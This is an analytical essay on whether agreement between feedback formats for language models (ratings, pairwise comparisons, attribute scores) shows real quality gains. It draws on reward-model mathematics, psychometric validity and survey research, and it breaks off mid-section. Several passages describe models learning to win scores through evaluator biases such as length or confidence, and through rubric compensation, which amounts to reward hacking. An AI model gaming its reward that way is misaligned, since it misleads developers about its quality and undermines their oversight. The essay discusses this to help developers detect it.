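# Agreement across feedback formats as evidence that training improved real quality

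## Feedback formats and the claim that agreement between them shows quality

Developers improve language models with feedback, meaning judgments of how good particular responses are. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, gives each judgment in a feedback format, which can be a score on a scale, a choice between two responses, or a set of scores for separate properties. The developer turns the judgments into numbers and trains the model to produce responses with higher numbers. To find out whether the training worked, the developer usually collects more judgments.

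Suppose the training used ratings from 1 to 7, and the new model earns higher ratings than the old one. The new model may be better, or it may only have learned to produce what evaluators rate highly, which might be something like a tidy layout. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) set up a small version of this situation. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rate about 24,600 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small, now obsolete model. They fitted a scoring model to the ratings and used it to pick the highest-scoring of 64 fresh responses to each new prompt. When people rated the results, the picked responses beat those of a fixed reference model about 5 percentage points more often than Alpaca's ordinary responses did.

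That figure fits both explanations. A natural next step is to collect judgments in another format and check whether the gain remains. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied what such agreement between methods can prove, and the answer depends on what the formats share.

### The same two answers in three formats

A Likert rating is a score for one response on a short ordered scale. Bansal and colleagues used a scale from 1, for a useless or even damaging response, to 7, for one that the evaluator could not think how to improve. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with "equal" as a third option. Multi-attribute feedback is a set of separate scores for several named properties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which annotators scored each of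 two responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then chose between them.

A Likert rating, in the narrower sense, scores one response by itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also uses "Likert scale" for graded comparisons of two responses, which run from "A much better" to "B much better".

One prompt in the study by Bansal and colleagues asked for Manchester United's all-time leading goal scorer. One answer correctly named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals. The other named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414. Three annotators rated each answer, and three others compared the two. Nobody collected attribute scores for this pair, so those in the table are invented to show the format.

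| Format | Rooney, 253 goals | Chapman, 414 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating (1 to 7) | 7 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | preferred by all three annotators | preferred by none |
| Attribute scores (0 to 4, invented) | correctness 4, coherence 4, verbosity 1 | correctness 0, coherence 4, verbosity 1 |

All three formats put the Rooney answer first, but they carry different information. The comparison shows only which answer was preferred, while the ratings also show by how much. The attribute scores show that the gap is only in correctness.

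Another pair from the same study came out differently. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and two people of the same gender, among other rules. Neither answer contained a blank. The shorter one received an average rating of 4. The longer one, a rambling story about an orange, received a 2, and its raters listed the rules it broke. Yet two of the three annotators who compared the answers picked the story, and one of them found the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". The raters were checking each response against its instructions, while at least one of the annotators comparing them was judging which failed answer was more interesting. Separate scores for instruction-following and interest would have kept these judgments separate.

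### From judgments to a training signal

Training requires scores for far more responses than evaluators can read, so developers often fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts how good the response is. How they fit it depends on the feedback format.

For ratings it is ordinary regression. Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and minimised the squared error

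$$L_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $f$ the reward model's raw output, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rescaled rating is 0.5, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.01 and a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.16.

A comparison supplies no number to predict, so developers need some assumption about how hidden quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course based on the textbook, derives step by step. Each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that an evaluator prefers $i$ to $j$ is

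$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad p_i = e^{r_i}$$

The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. It is convenient because a neural network can output any real number as the reward $r$. The best reward model is then the one that makes the evaluators' actual choices most probable, and taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives the loss for one comparison:

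$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the alternative, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, so a reward of 3 has no meaning in isolation. The best model of Wang and colleagues produced rewards from −33.50 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark. The data is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown with it, and both may be wrong.

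Plain Bradley-Terry training doesn't handle ties or use the strength of a preference. Bansal and colleagues dropped their "equal" pairs before fitting. Wang and colleagues recorded strength on a scale from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better) and got a more accurate reward model by multiplying the loss by that number.

For attribute scores, Wang and colleagues trained a model with five outputs, one per attribute, again by squared error. Somebody then has to decide how much each attribute counts, because training another model against these scores requires a single reward. The same decision comes up with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

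$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Take a rubric with one criterion of each kind. A response that misses only the essential point scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. So does a response that gets the essential point right and misses the important and the optional ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property compensation: a response can win back the reward for a critical failure by meeting easier criteria.

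The evidence is mixed on whether these losses, which are mathematically quite different, produce different reward models from the same evaluators. Wang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter base model and collected both kinds of data on the same prompts and responses. They got 93.0% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from helpfulness ratings and 92.7% from comparisons that used preference strength. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression did much better across a pool of base models, but that its lead was much smaller for the stronger ones. So with a strong base model, the choice of loss probably explains little of any difference between formats, and the judgments themselves are the more likely source.

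A developer can use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The language model itself does not change; Bansal and colleagues improved Alpaca's output this way, with $n = 64$. In reinforcement learning the developer adjusts the language model $\pi$ itself so as to maximise

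$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Some developers skip the reward model. For example, Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model directly on 1-to-10 scores from a language-model judge.

Each of these methods searches for responses with high scores, whatever the reason for the score. The top response out of 64 may be the best, or it may rank first because the reward model misses its flaws. Scoring errors that look harmless on a typical response therefore matter more after training.

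### Format artifacts, shared bias and agreement

A format artifact is a difference in scores caused by the format rather than by the quality of the responses. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), changing the scale to seven levels lowered one model judge's humor scores by 7.63 percentage points, and changing it to three levels raised the same judge's relevance scores by 5.87 points, though the texts were the same. The ranking of the texts barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.963. Such an artifact would distort a comparison of average scores but barely affect a comparison of rankings. Other formats have their own distortions, some of which change the rankings.

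Shared evaluator bias is an error that the same evaluators make in every format. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, a habit that doesn't depend on the form of the question. In the Manchester United case, one of the annotators who compared the answers had checked them on Google, while one of those who gave the Rooney answer a 7 wrote only that it "seems factual". If nobody had looked anything up, the Chapman answer, which was equally fluent and gave a more impressive number of goals, might well have received a 7 and won the comparison too, in which case the formats would have agreed on the wrong answer.

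Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, for instance when a different annotator makes them. On 500 comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choices against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Reliability can differ between formats even when the experts and the material are the same. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when five experts judged paintings by both comparing and scoring them, they agreed more in their comparisons than in their scores in at least 14 of 15 groups of judgments. Reliability also depends on which data researchers remove. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.489 for their raw preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The figure rose to 0.878 after they removed outlying annotations and pairs with no clear winner, so the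 higher figure describes the pairs on which people could agree.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that aim to measure the same property. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built this idea into a formal test in 1959. Its counterpart, discriminant validity, is low enough agreement between measures of different properties, such as correctness and length, to show that evaluators can tell them apart. In the Nvidia data, the strength of preference between two responses had a high correlation, 0.90, with the difference in their helpfulness scores. But annotators gave both judgments in one sitting, scores first, so some of the agreement may come from people staying consistent with themselves. Annotators also consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the scores missed.

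### What "quality" has to mean first

None of this can show that a format tracks quality until somebody defines quality. For the goal-scorer question, the obvious meaning is correctness, which can be checked against the club's records. Such records are an external criterion, evidence of quality that does not come from the evaluators' opinions. For a request to plan a trip, quality might mean usefulness, which depends on whether the traveller can follow the plan. For a poem, preference may be the only standard. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and complains that a single reward then has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste.

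Preferences also depend on who is judging and what instructions they follow. In the main human study by Bansal and colleagues, the judges were 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their instructions listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, in no order of priority, and left the rest to their own judgment. The guidelines behind the Nvidia data rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favor the shorter response when all else is equal. Two careful people, each using a different one of these documents, could disagree about the same pair of responses without either making a mistake. A written rubric does not remove the difficulty, because it can leave things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained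 model, while judges without one preferred the original.

### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that agreement between feedback formats shows quality, so if a model trained on ratings also does better in comparisons and on attribute scores, its responses really are better. The weak form is that agreement rules out artifacts of one format, so the model has learned more than how to earn high ratings.

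A schematic equation separates them. It ignores differences of scale between formats and treats the sources of error as additive, which real ones need not be. Let $\Delta S_{e,f}$ be the change in a model's score after training when evaluators $e$ judge it in format $f$:

$$\Delta S_{e,f} = \Delta Q + \Delta B_e + \Delta A_f + \text{noise}$$

Here $\Delta Q$ is the change in quality, $\Delta B_e$ is the change in whatever these evaluators wrongly reward in every format, and $\Delta A_f$ is the change in whatever is wrongly rewarded only in format $f$. After training on ratings, a higher rating could come from any of the three. If the same evaluators then make comparisons instead, $\Delta A_{\text{comparison}}$ replaces $\Delta A_{\text{rating}}$. If the two formats have different weaknesses, $\Delta A_{\text{comparison}}$ should be small, and the improvement that remains, the retained gain,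 is roughly $\Delta Q + \Delta B_e$.

That is enough for the weak form. The strong form also needs $\Delta B_e$ to be close to zero, and adding more formats doesn't help with this if the evaluators stay the same. If the evaluators like confident answers and training has made the model more confident, the gain will show up in every format they use.

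## When agreement between formats is evidence of quality

Psychological tests have the same problem. A questionnaire meant to measure honesty also measures how people fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of a property and the procedure used to measure it. If two tests use the same procedure, the procedure alone can make their scores agree. They argued that validation requires agreement between independent procedures.

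They used the same idea to distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a property by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Independence is a matter of degree, so the two lie on a continuum. If annotators rate the same responses twice, a week apart, on the same 1-to-7 scale, the agreement between their ratings is reliability. If other people with other instructions compare those responses in pairs, agreement with the ratings is much closer to validity. Nvidia's annotators scored two responses and then chose between them in one sitting, so agreement between their scores and choices falls somewhere in the middle.

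A measure can be highly reliable and have almost no validity. Campbell and Fiske reprinted figures from a 1934 study in which Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's character through peer ratings and a word-association test. The peer ratings of honesty had a reliability of 0.80, but their correlation with the word-association score for honesty was only 0.12. The correlation is low partly because of noise, since the word-association score had a reliability of just 0.38. Even if both methods measured exactly the same thing, these reliabilities would limit the correlation to about 0.55 (the square root of 0.80 × 0.38). The actual correlation is far below that limit, so the word-association test mostly failed to measure whatever the peers were rating consistently.

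A feedback "method" has two parts, the format and the evaluator. Campbell and Fiske suggested something similar when they discussed Chi's 1937 study of ratings, in which each rater could count as a separate method. Switching from ratings to comparisons while keeping the same annotators changes only the format. Campbell and Fiske didn't expect methods to be completely independent in practice. They thought the most researchers could hope for was perhaps "relative validity", meaning agreement about a property beyond what the methods share. Estimating this requires measures of several properties at once, which their multitrait-multimethod matrix brings together.

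### What the scores have in common

A little algebra shows how much a correlation between two formats leaves open. Write the score of response $i$ in format $f$ as

$$S_{if} = \lambda_f Q_i + \beta_f B_i + \alpha_f A_{if} + \varepsilon_{if}$$

This equation applies the earlier one to a single response instead of a change after training. $Q$ is quality, $B$ is shared evaluator bias, $A$ is the format artifact and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The loadings $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the weights on $Q$, $B$ and $A$. For ratings, $S$ is the average rating. For comparisons, it can be the Bradley-Terry reward that best fits the response's wins and losses.

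The developer's purpose determines what belongs in $Q$ and what belongs in $B$. Campbell and Fiske noticed that a habit of answering that one tester wants to remove can be the trait another wants to study. For example, a preference for short answers is a bias if the developer wants only correctness, but it is part of quality under the Nvidia guidelines.

Now put $Q$, $B$, $A$ and $S$ on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the components of the score are uncorrelated with one another. Multiplying out the scores in formats 1 and 2 gives sixteen products. Fourteen of them pair uncorrelated components and average to zero, which leaves

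$$\text{Cov}(S_1, S_2) = \lambda_1\lambda_2 + \beta_1\beta_2$$

Since both scores have variance 1, this covariance is also their correlation. It doesn't include the format artifacts, but it does include the shared bias, which enters in the same way as quality. The table gives three cases, with the same loadings in both formats.

| Quality loading | Bias loading | Correlation between formats | Share due to quality | Correlation if the second format has new evaluators without the bias |
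|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50 | 2% | 0.01 |

A developer who sees a correlation of 0.50 can't tell which of these rows applies. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.50 more precise.

Reliability data can separate a format's artifacts from noise. If the same evaluators repeat the same format, the artifact also contributes to the correlation between the two rounds, which is $\lambda^2 + \beta^2 + \alpha^2$. Suppose this correlation is 0.70 in each format and the correlation between formats is 0.50. Then artifacts account for 0.20 of the variance in each format and noise for the remaining 0.30, but the 0.50 is still an unknown mixture of quality and shared bias.

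The last column shows a way to split it. If different people make the comparisons, and their biases are unrelated to those of the raters, the $\beta_1\beta_2$ term disappears. The correlation then falls by half in the first row, barely changes in the second, and falls almost to zero in the third. This only works if the new evaluators have different biases. Replacing one language-model judge with another doesn't remove the term if both favor long answers.

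The assumption that the components are uncorrelated also fails in real data. For instance, a model may write more confidently when its answer is correct, which would make confident answers better on average. If quality and bias have a correlation of $\rho$, the covariance gains an extra term, $\rho(\lambda_1\beta_2 + \beta_1\lambda_2)$. With all four loadings at 0.5 and $\rho = 0.2$, the correlation between formats rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Noise can also be shared between formats. If an annotator misreads a response, then both scores and compares it in one sitting, the same mistake affects both judgments and makes the formats agree more closely.

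### Updating on a gain that survives

Developers have some idea which row describes their situation, and Bayes' theorem shows how results from a second format should change their opinion. Suppose a model trained on ratings now gets higher ratings, which could be due to real quality, a rating artifact or shared evaluator bias. The same evaluators then compare the new model's responses with the old one's and prefer the new model's. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

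| Explanation of the higher ratings | Probability before the comparisons | Chance that the gain also appears in comparisons | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.63 |
| Rating-only artifact | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| Shared evaluator bias | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.675, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance for real quality is below 1 because noise in the comparisons can hide a small improvement. The chance for an artifact is above 0 because two formats may overlap a little, or the new model may win by luck.

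The result from the second format nearly rules out the artifact. It also slightly raises the probability of shared bias, from 0.25 to 0.30, because shared bias predicted the result almost as well as real quality did. The odds of real quality against shared bias hardly change, from 2:1 to about 2.1:1. Nearly all of the rise in the probability of real quality, from 0.50 to 0.63, comes from probability that the artifact lost.

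A negative result would have shifted the probabilities more. If the gain had vanished in the comparisons, the same figures would give a probability of 0.62 that it was an artifact, 0.23 that it reflected real quality and 0.15 that it came from shared bias. The test is worth running because it can provide substantial evidence that a developer has only trained a model to score well on a rating scale.

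Suppose that the same evaluators also score attributes, that the gain appears there too, and that the chances are the same as for comparisons. The probability of real quality is then 0.68, the probability of the artifact is 0.02, and the probability of shared bias stays at 0.30. It would take 26 further formats after the comparisons to bring the odds of quality against shared bias to 10 to 1. Even that number is too low, because it treats each format as an independent test for the bias, and a bias that has appeared in two formats will probably appear in a third.

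By contrast, a biased evaluator can't influence a check such as looking up the answers in a database. Suppose the chance that this check shows a gain is 0.85 if quality really improved and 0.20 under either of the other explanations. If it shows a gain after the comparisons have been made, the probability that quality really improved rises from 0.63 to 0.88.

The example treats the explanations as exclusive, but in practice a gain can come partly from better quality and partly from bias. Each of the three rows is then best read as a possible explanation for most of the gain.

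### What kind of independence agreement requires

Philosophers of science have debated the general version of this question for decades. The biologist Richard Levins, who worked with deliberately simplified models of populations, wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, turned the idea into a procedure that he called robustness analysis. Researchers measure or derive something in several independent ways, identify what stays the same and under what conditions, and explain the cases where it doesn't. The "peeling" question, on which the raters and the annotators making comparisons applied different standards, is a case that needs such an explanation.

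Wimsatt's arithmetic shows why the method is attractive. If each of $m$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is $p_0^m$. Three independent formats that each mislead 20% of the time would all mislead only 0.8% of the time. But if half of that 20% comes from an evaluator bias that affects all three at once, the probability that all three mislead is a little over 10%, and adding more formats cannot bring it below 10%. Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between methods that researchers wrongly believe to be independent.

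The mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria, is an example of this. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) recounts how researchers in the 1950s and 1960s saw it under both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several different ways, and even in living bacteria with a special stain. Work on its function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think it was an artifact, a view that gained support partly because of new ways of preserving the bacteria.

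Stegenga and Menon conclude that two agreeing results are guaranteed to confirm a hypothesis more than either does alone if they are independent *conditional on the hypothesis*, and that using different materials or theories is not enough. Conditional independence means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. The strengths of the two pieces of evidence then multiply. Feedback formats fail this test if, among responses of *equal* quality, the ones with higher ratings also win more comparisons, because the formats then share something besides quality. In the notation above, the covariance at a fixed level of quality is $\beta_1\beta_2$. Ratings and comparisons can fail the test badly if the same person produces both, even though the formats look very different.

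When two methods share an assumption, Stegenga and Menon worry only if it might be false. Ratings and comparisons of English text both rely on annotators being able to read English, which is harmless. They may also both rely on annotators being able to spot a false statement about football, which is much less certain.

More independence is usually better, but not always. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found cases in which two positive reports from a single instrument confirm a hypothesis more than one report each from two independent instruments. In one example, the hypothesis's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80 with the single instrument and to 0.77 with two. This happens because an unreliable instrument in their model gives random answers, so a second positive report from the same instrument makes it less likely that its answers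 are random. If trust in the instrument was low to begin with, this can outweigh the benefit of independence.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faulty scientific instruments usually have a systematic bias and repeat their errors. When Claveau changed the model to reflect this, the result reversed. For example, if a hypothesis has a probability of 0.50, a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 20% chance of being biased towards "yes", then by Claveau's formulas one positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.69. A second report from the same source leaves it at 0.69, because a biased source would have reported "yes" again regardless. A second positive report from an independent source raises it to 0.84.

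Both kinds of unreliability occur in feedback. Some annotators click at random, like the instrument in Bovens and Hartmann's model, and asking them again will expose the problem. Asking again won't expose a bias toward confident answers, because an annotator with that bias, like the instrument in Claveau's model, will favor them each time. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, make the general point that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability.

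Two feedback formats that use the same evaluators are partially independent, like the two experiments in Claveau's main example. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from the physics laboratory CERN but had its own detector. The error came from a defect in OPERA's detector that ICARUS's detector didn't have. If the error had been in the beam, ICARUS might well have reproduced it. Similarly, a new feedback format can reveal errors caused by the old format, but if the evaluators are the same, it might well reproduce errors that come from them.

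Claveau extended the model to partially independent sources and found exceptions to the rule that more independence gives more confirmation, though only where a source's chance of being reliable was below about 0.18. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions even for sources that were probably reliable, when the sources tested different consequences of the hypothesis. They call the thesis, at best, an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

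Schupbach takes a different approach in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. On this account, a new method adds support when the favored explanation predicts the same result again and a remaining rival predicts a different one. The methods don't have to be independent in general, and Schupbach points out that in many famous cases of robustness they are nearly identical. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected the cause was peculiar to that plant, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also jiggled. Then he tried inorganic matter, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and its movement ruled out any kind of life force. The experiments had almost everything in common, including the water, but each was valuable because some rival explanation predicted that the motion would stop.

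This fits feedback formats better than a demand for overall independence, and it gives a limit on what a second format can do. Schupbach divides the possibilities into the favored explanation $H$, the rival that the new test targets, and a catch-all $C$ for everything else. If the test eliminates its target completely, and $H$ was certain to pass, his formula reduces to

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + c\,P(C)}$$

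where $c$ is the chance that the result would also appear under the catch-all. In the invented example, the comparisons target the rating artifact, and shared bias is the catch-all. Even an ideal comparison format, one that no rating artifact could survive, would only raise real quality from 0.50 to 0.67 if shared bias was also certain to pass ($c = 1$). To get further, a developer has to make $c$ smaller, and the way to do that is to change the evaluators or check the answers.

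Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it fails for many computer models, because explaining their agreement requires something about the models as well as something about the world. Harris notes that the same is true of ordinary measurements. A bathroom scale shows the right number both because of a person's weight and because the scale works. Likewise, the hypothesis that a language model has improved predicts that it will win comparisons only when combined with the assumption that the evaluators can recognize the improvement. If they can't, a real gain may not show up in any format.

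### The objection that validity is about causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition doesn't mention correlation, and they reject the idea that validity consists of agreement between tests.

Suppose a model's longer answers are usually more correct, and evaluators respond only to length. Ratings and comparisons will agree closely, and both will correlate with correctness. But neither format measures correctness, since fixing an error without changing an answer's length would not change its score. If a developer trains on the ratings, the model can raise its scores in both formats by writing longer answers, without becoming more correct.

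The same group had drawn a related distinction in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. A model of the differences between people does not, they argue there, justify causal conclusions about what happens within one person. There is a similar gap between differences among responses and the effect of training on a model. In the notation above, and leaving out artifacts and noise, training changes the score in format $f$ by

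$$\Delta S_f = \lambda_f\,\Delta Q + \beta_f\,\Delta B$$

In the best row of the first table, the loadings are 0.7 on quality and 0.1 on the biased feature, and 98% of the agreement is due to quality. Both formats show a gain of 0.30 if training raises quality by 0.43 standard deviations, but they show the same gain if training leaves quality unchanged and raises the biased feature by 3 standard deviations. Three standard deviations would be an extreme value among the original responses, but it is much less extreme after a whole training run that reinforces whatever raises the score.

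Feedback may also fail the requirement that the attribute exist, because "overall quality" may be only a weighting of correctness, clarity and tone that somebody chose. In that case, the scores from different formats have no single underlying cause. A developer can partly avoid this problem by making the claim about a narrower, definite property, such as whether an answer correctly names the top scorer.

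I think the objection is right about what validity means, but it does not make agreement useless as evidence.

In the example, the comparisons lowered the probability of a rating artifact from 0.25 to 0.07 because competing causal explanations predict different correlations. This is an inference about causes, even though the data is only a pattern of agreement.

Researchers can also test the causal claim directly by editing answers. This is easier than in psychology, where nobody can change a child's honesty and hold everything else fixed. For example, researchers can put the wrong name in the Rooney answer without changing its length, tone or number of goals. If correctness affects the scores, the edited answer should get lower ratings and lose comparisons. Researchers can also make a wrong answer sound more confident without correcting it. Any rise in its scores is a direct estimate of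 the evaluators' bias toward confidence, and a similar rise in both formats means that the bias is shared. However, these edits only test for biases that somebody has thought of, and the model may learn to exploit others during training.

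## Choosing formats whose errors differ

A second format can expose an error in the first only if it does not make the same error. A developer who trained a model on ratings therefore has to know which errors ratings tend to produce and which other format produces different ones. Survey researchers and psychologists have compared formats for decades, mostly by asking people about values, job candidates and consumer goods. More recent experiments use language models as judges.

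### Rating and ranking the same list

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment on what people value in children. Respondents were randomly given one of three questionnaires, each listing the same 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience, good manners and curiosity. Two of them, which differed only in whether they said "he" or "a child", asked for a partial ranking, in which people picked the three most important qualities, the most important of those, the three least important, and the least important of all. The third asked people to rate each quality from 1, "not at all important", to 5, "extremely important".

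Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that rankings and ratings put the qualities in a similar order on average but differed in what they implied about how one person's values relate to each other. Among the 973 respondents who were parents, the rank correlation between the average rankings and the average ratings was 0.966, according to a longer report on the experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*. Honesty came first in both formats, and "acting like a child should" came last.

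The difference showed up in factor analysis, a method for finding hidden dimensions that explain why some answers go together. The rankings fitted a single dimension, with obedience, manners and neatness at one end and good judgment, responsibility and curiosity at the other. The ratings needed two dimensions, one for conformity and one for self-direction, which were positively correlated (0.678). People who valued obedience seemed to care less about curiosity in the rankings but more about it in the ratings.

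Both patterns come partly from the formats. A person's ranking scores always add up to the same total, so the variance of the total is zero. If there are $k$ items with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then

$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With 13 qualities, that is a correlation of about −0.08 even if everybody ranks them at random. Ratings have the opposite problem. Some people give high ratings to everything, so person $p$'s rating of item $j$ is roughly $R_{pj} = L_p + V_{pj}$, where $L$ is the person's general generosity and $V$ is what they think of that item. If generosity is unrelated to the opinions, the covariance between two items is

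$$\text{Cov}(R_j, R_k) = \text{Var}(L) + \text{Cov}(V_j, V_k)$$

and the first term pushes every pair of items towards a positive correlation.

The longer report made the formats comparable by subtracting one rating dimension from the other, which cancels out generosity, and comparing the difference with the single ranking dimension. The two rating dimensions had a correlation of 0.678, which means that about 84% of their variance lies in their sum and only 16% in their difference, so the ratings mostly recorded how important people said everything was. The parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variance in the ranking dimension, but only 27% of the variance in the rating difference. The report counts this in favor of rankings, although it says that the one-dimensional model did not fit the rankings very well.

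These respondents were judging qualities, while evaluators of language models judge responses, but generosity affects both kinds of rating in the same way. If a generous annotator happens to rate the new model's responses and a strict one rates the old model's, the new model can get higher ratings even if its responses are no better. Having one person compare both responses removes this artifact. Close agreement on averages, such as the 0.966, can also hide differences in how the formats judge individual responses. Ratings and comparisons could rank ten language models in almost the same order while rewarding different features in individual responses, and training picks up those features.

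### Whether the differences come from people who rate everything alike

The form-resistant correlation hypothesis is that the associations among values, and between values and other variables, stay the same whatever the format. The 1980 results contradict it, at least in that simple form. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) tested a possible reason, using answers from 466 adults in the same survey. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that some people avoid hard choices by rating every quality as equally and highly desirable. When they left those people out, the ratings gave results much like those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method.

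That conclusion assumes that people who give equal ratings are avoiding a choice, but they may value the items equally. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same participants rank and rate 42 values, state their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge how acceptable 74 kinds of behavior were. They checked 36 associations that ought to exist, such as one between valuing honesty and disapproving of a dishonest act. Overall, ratings predicted these attitudes and judgments better than rankings did. Ratings also tended to do better among participants who made few or only moderate distinctions in their ratings, the kind of people Krosnick and Alwin suspected of avoiding hard choices. So for at least some of these people, the equal ratings were informative and the forced ranking added noise.

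Most early studies either gave the formats to different people or gave both to the same people in one sitting. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, questioned 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel twice, at least two months apart, about 17 aspects of a job. One group ranked both times, one rated both times, and two switched formats. The groups that kept the same format are the right baseline for those that switched, because they show how much answers change between sessions anyway.

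Moors and colleagues sorted people by which aspects of a job they favored relative to their own average. One class cared most about intrinsic aspects, such as interesting work and the use of initiative, and another about extrinsic ones. Both classes appeared in each format and on each occasion. The ratings also produced a class of people who hardly distinguished between the items, which can't happen in a ranking. People ranking the items were more likely to pick those at the start of the list, an artifact that didn't appear in the ratings. *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences* uses Dutch data like these to propose a modified version of the hypothesis, in which the same preferences guide some groups in both formats while other groups exist in only one.

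Ratings can hide real differences, while rankings or forced comparisons can create false ones. These errors seem nearly opposite, so each feedback format is a useful check on the other.

### Judging responses together or apart

A Likert rating differs from a pairwise comparison in that the evaluator gives a number instead of a choice and usually sees one response instead of two. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) isolated the second difference by always asking people how much they would pay and changing only whether they saw the options side by side.

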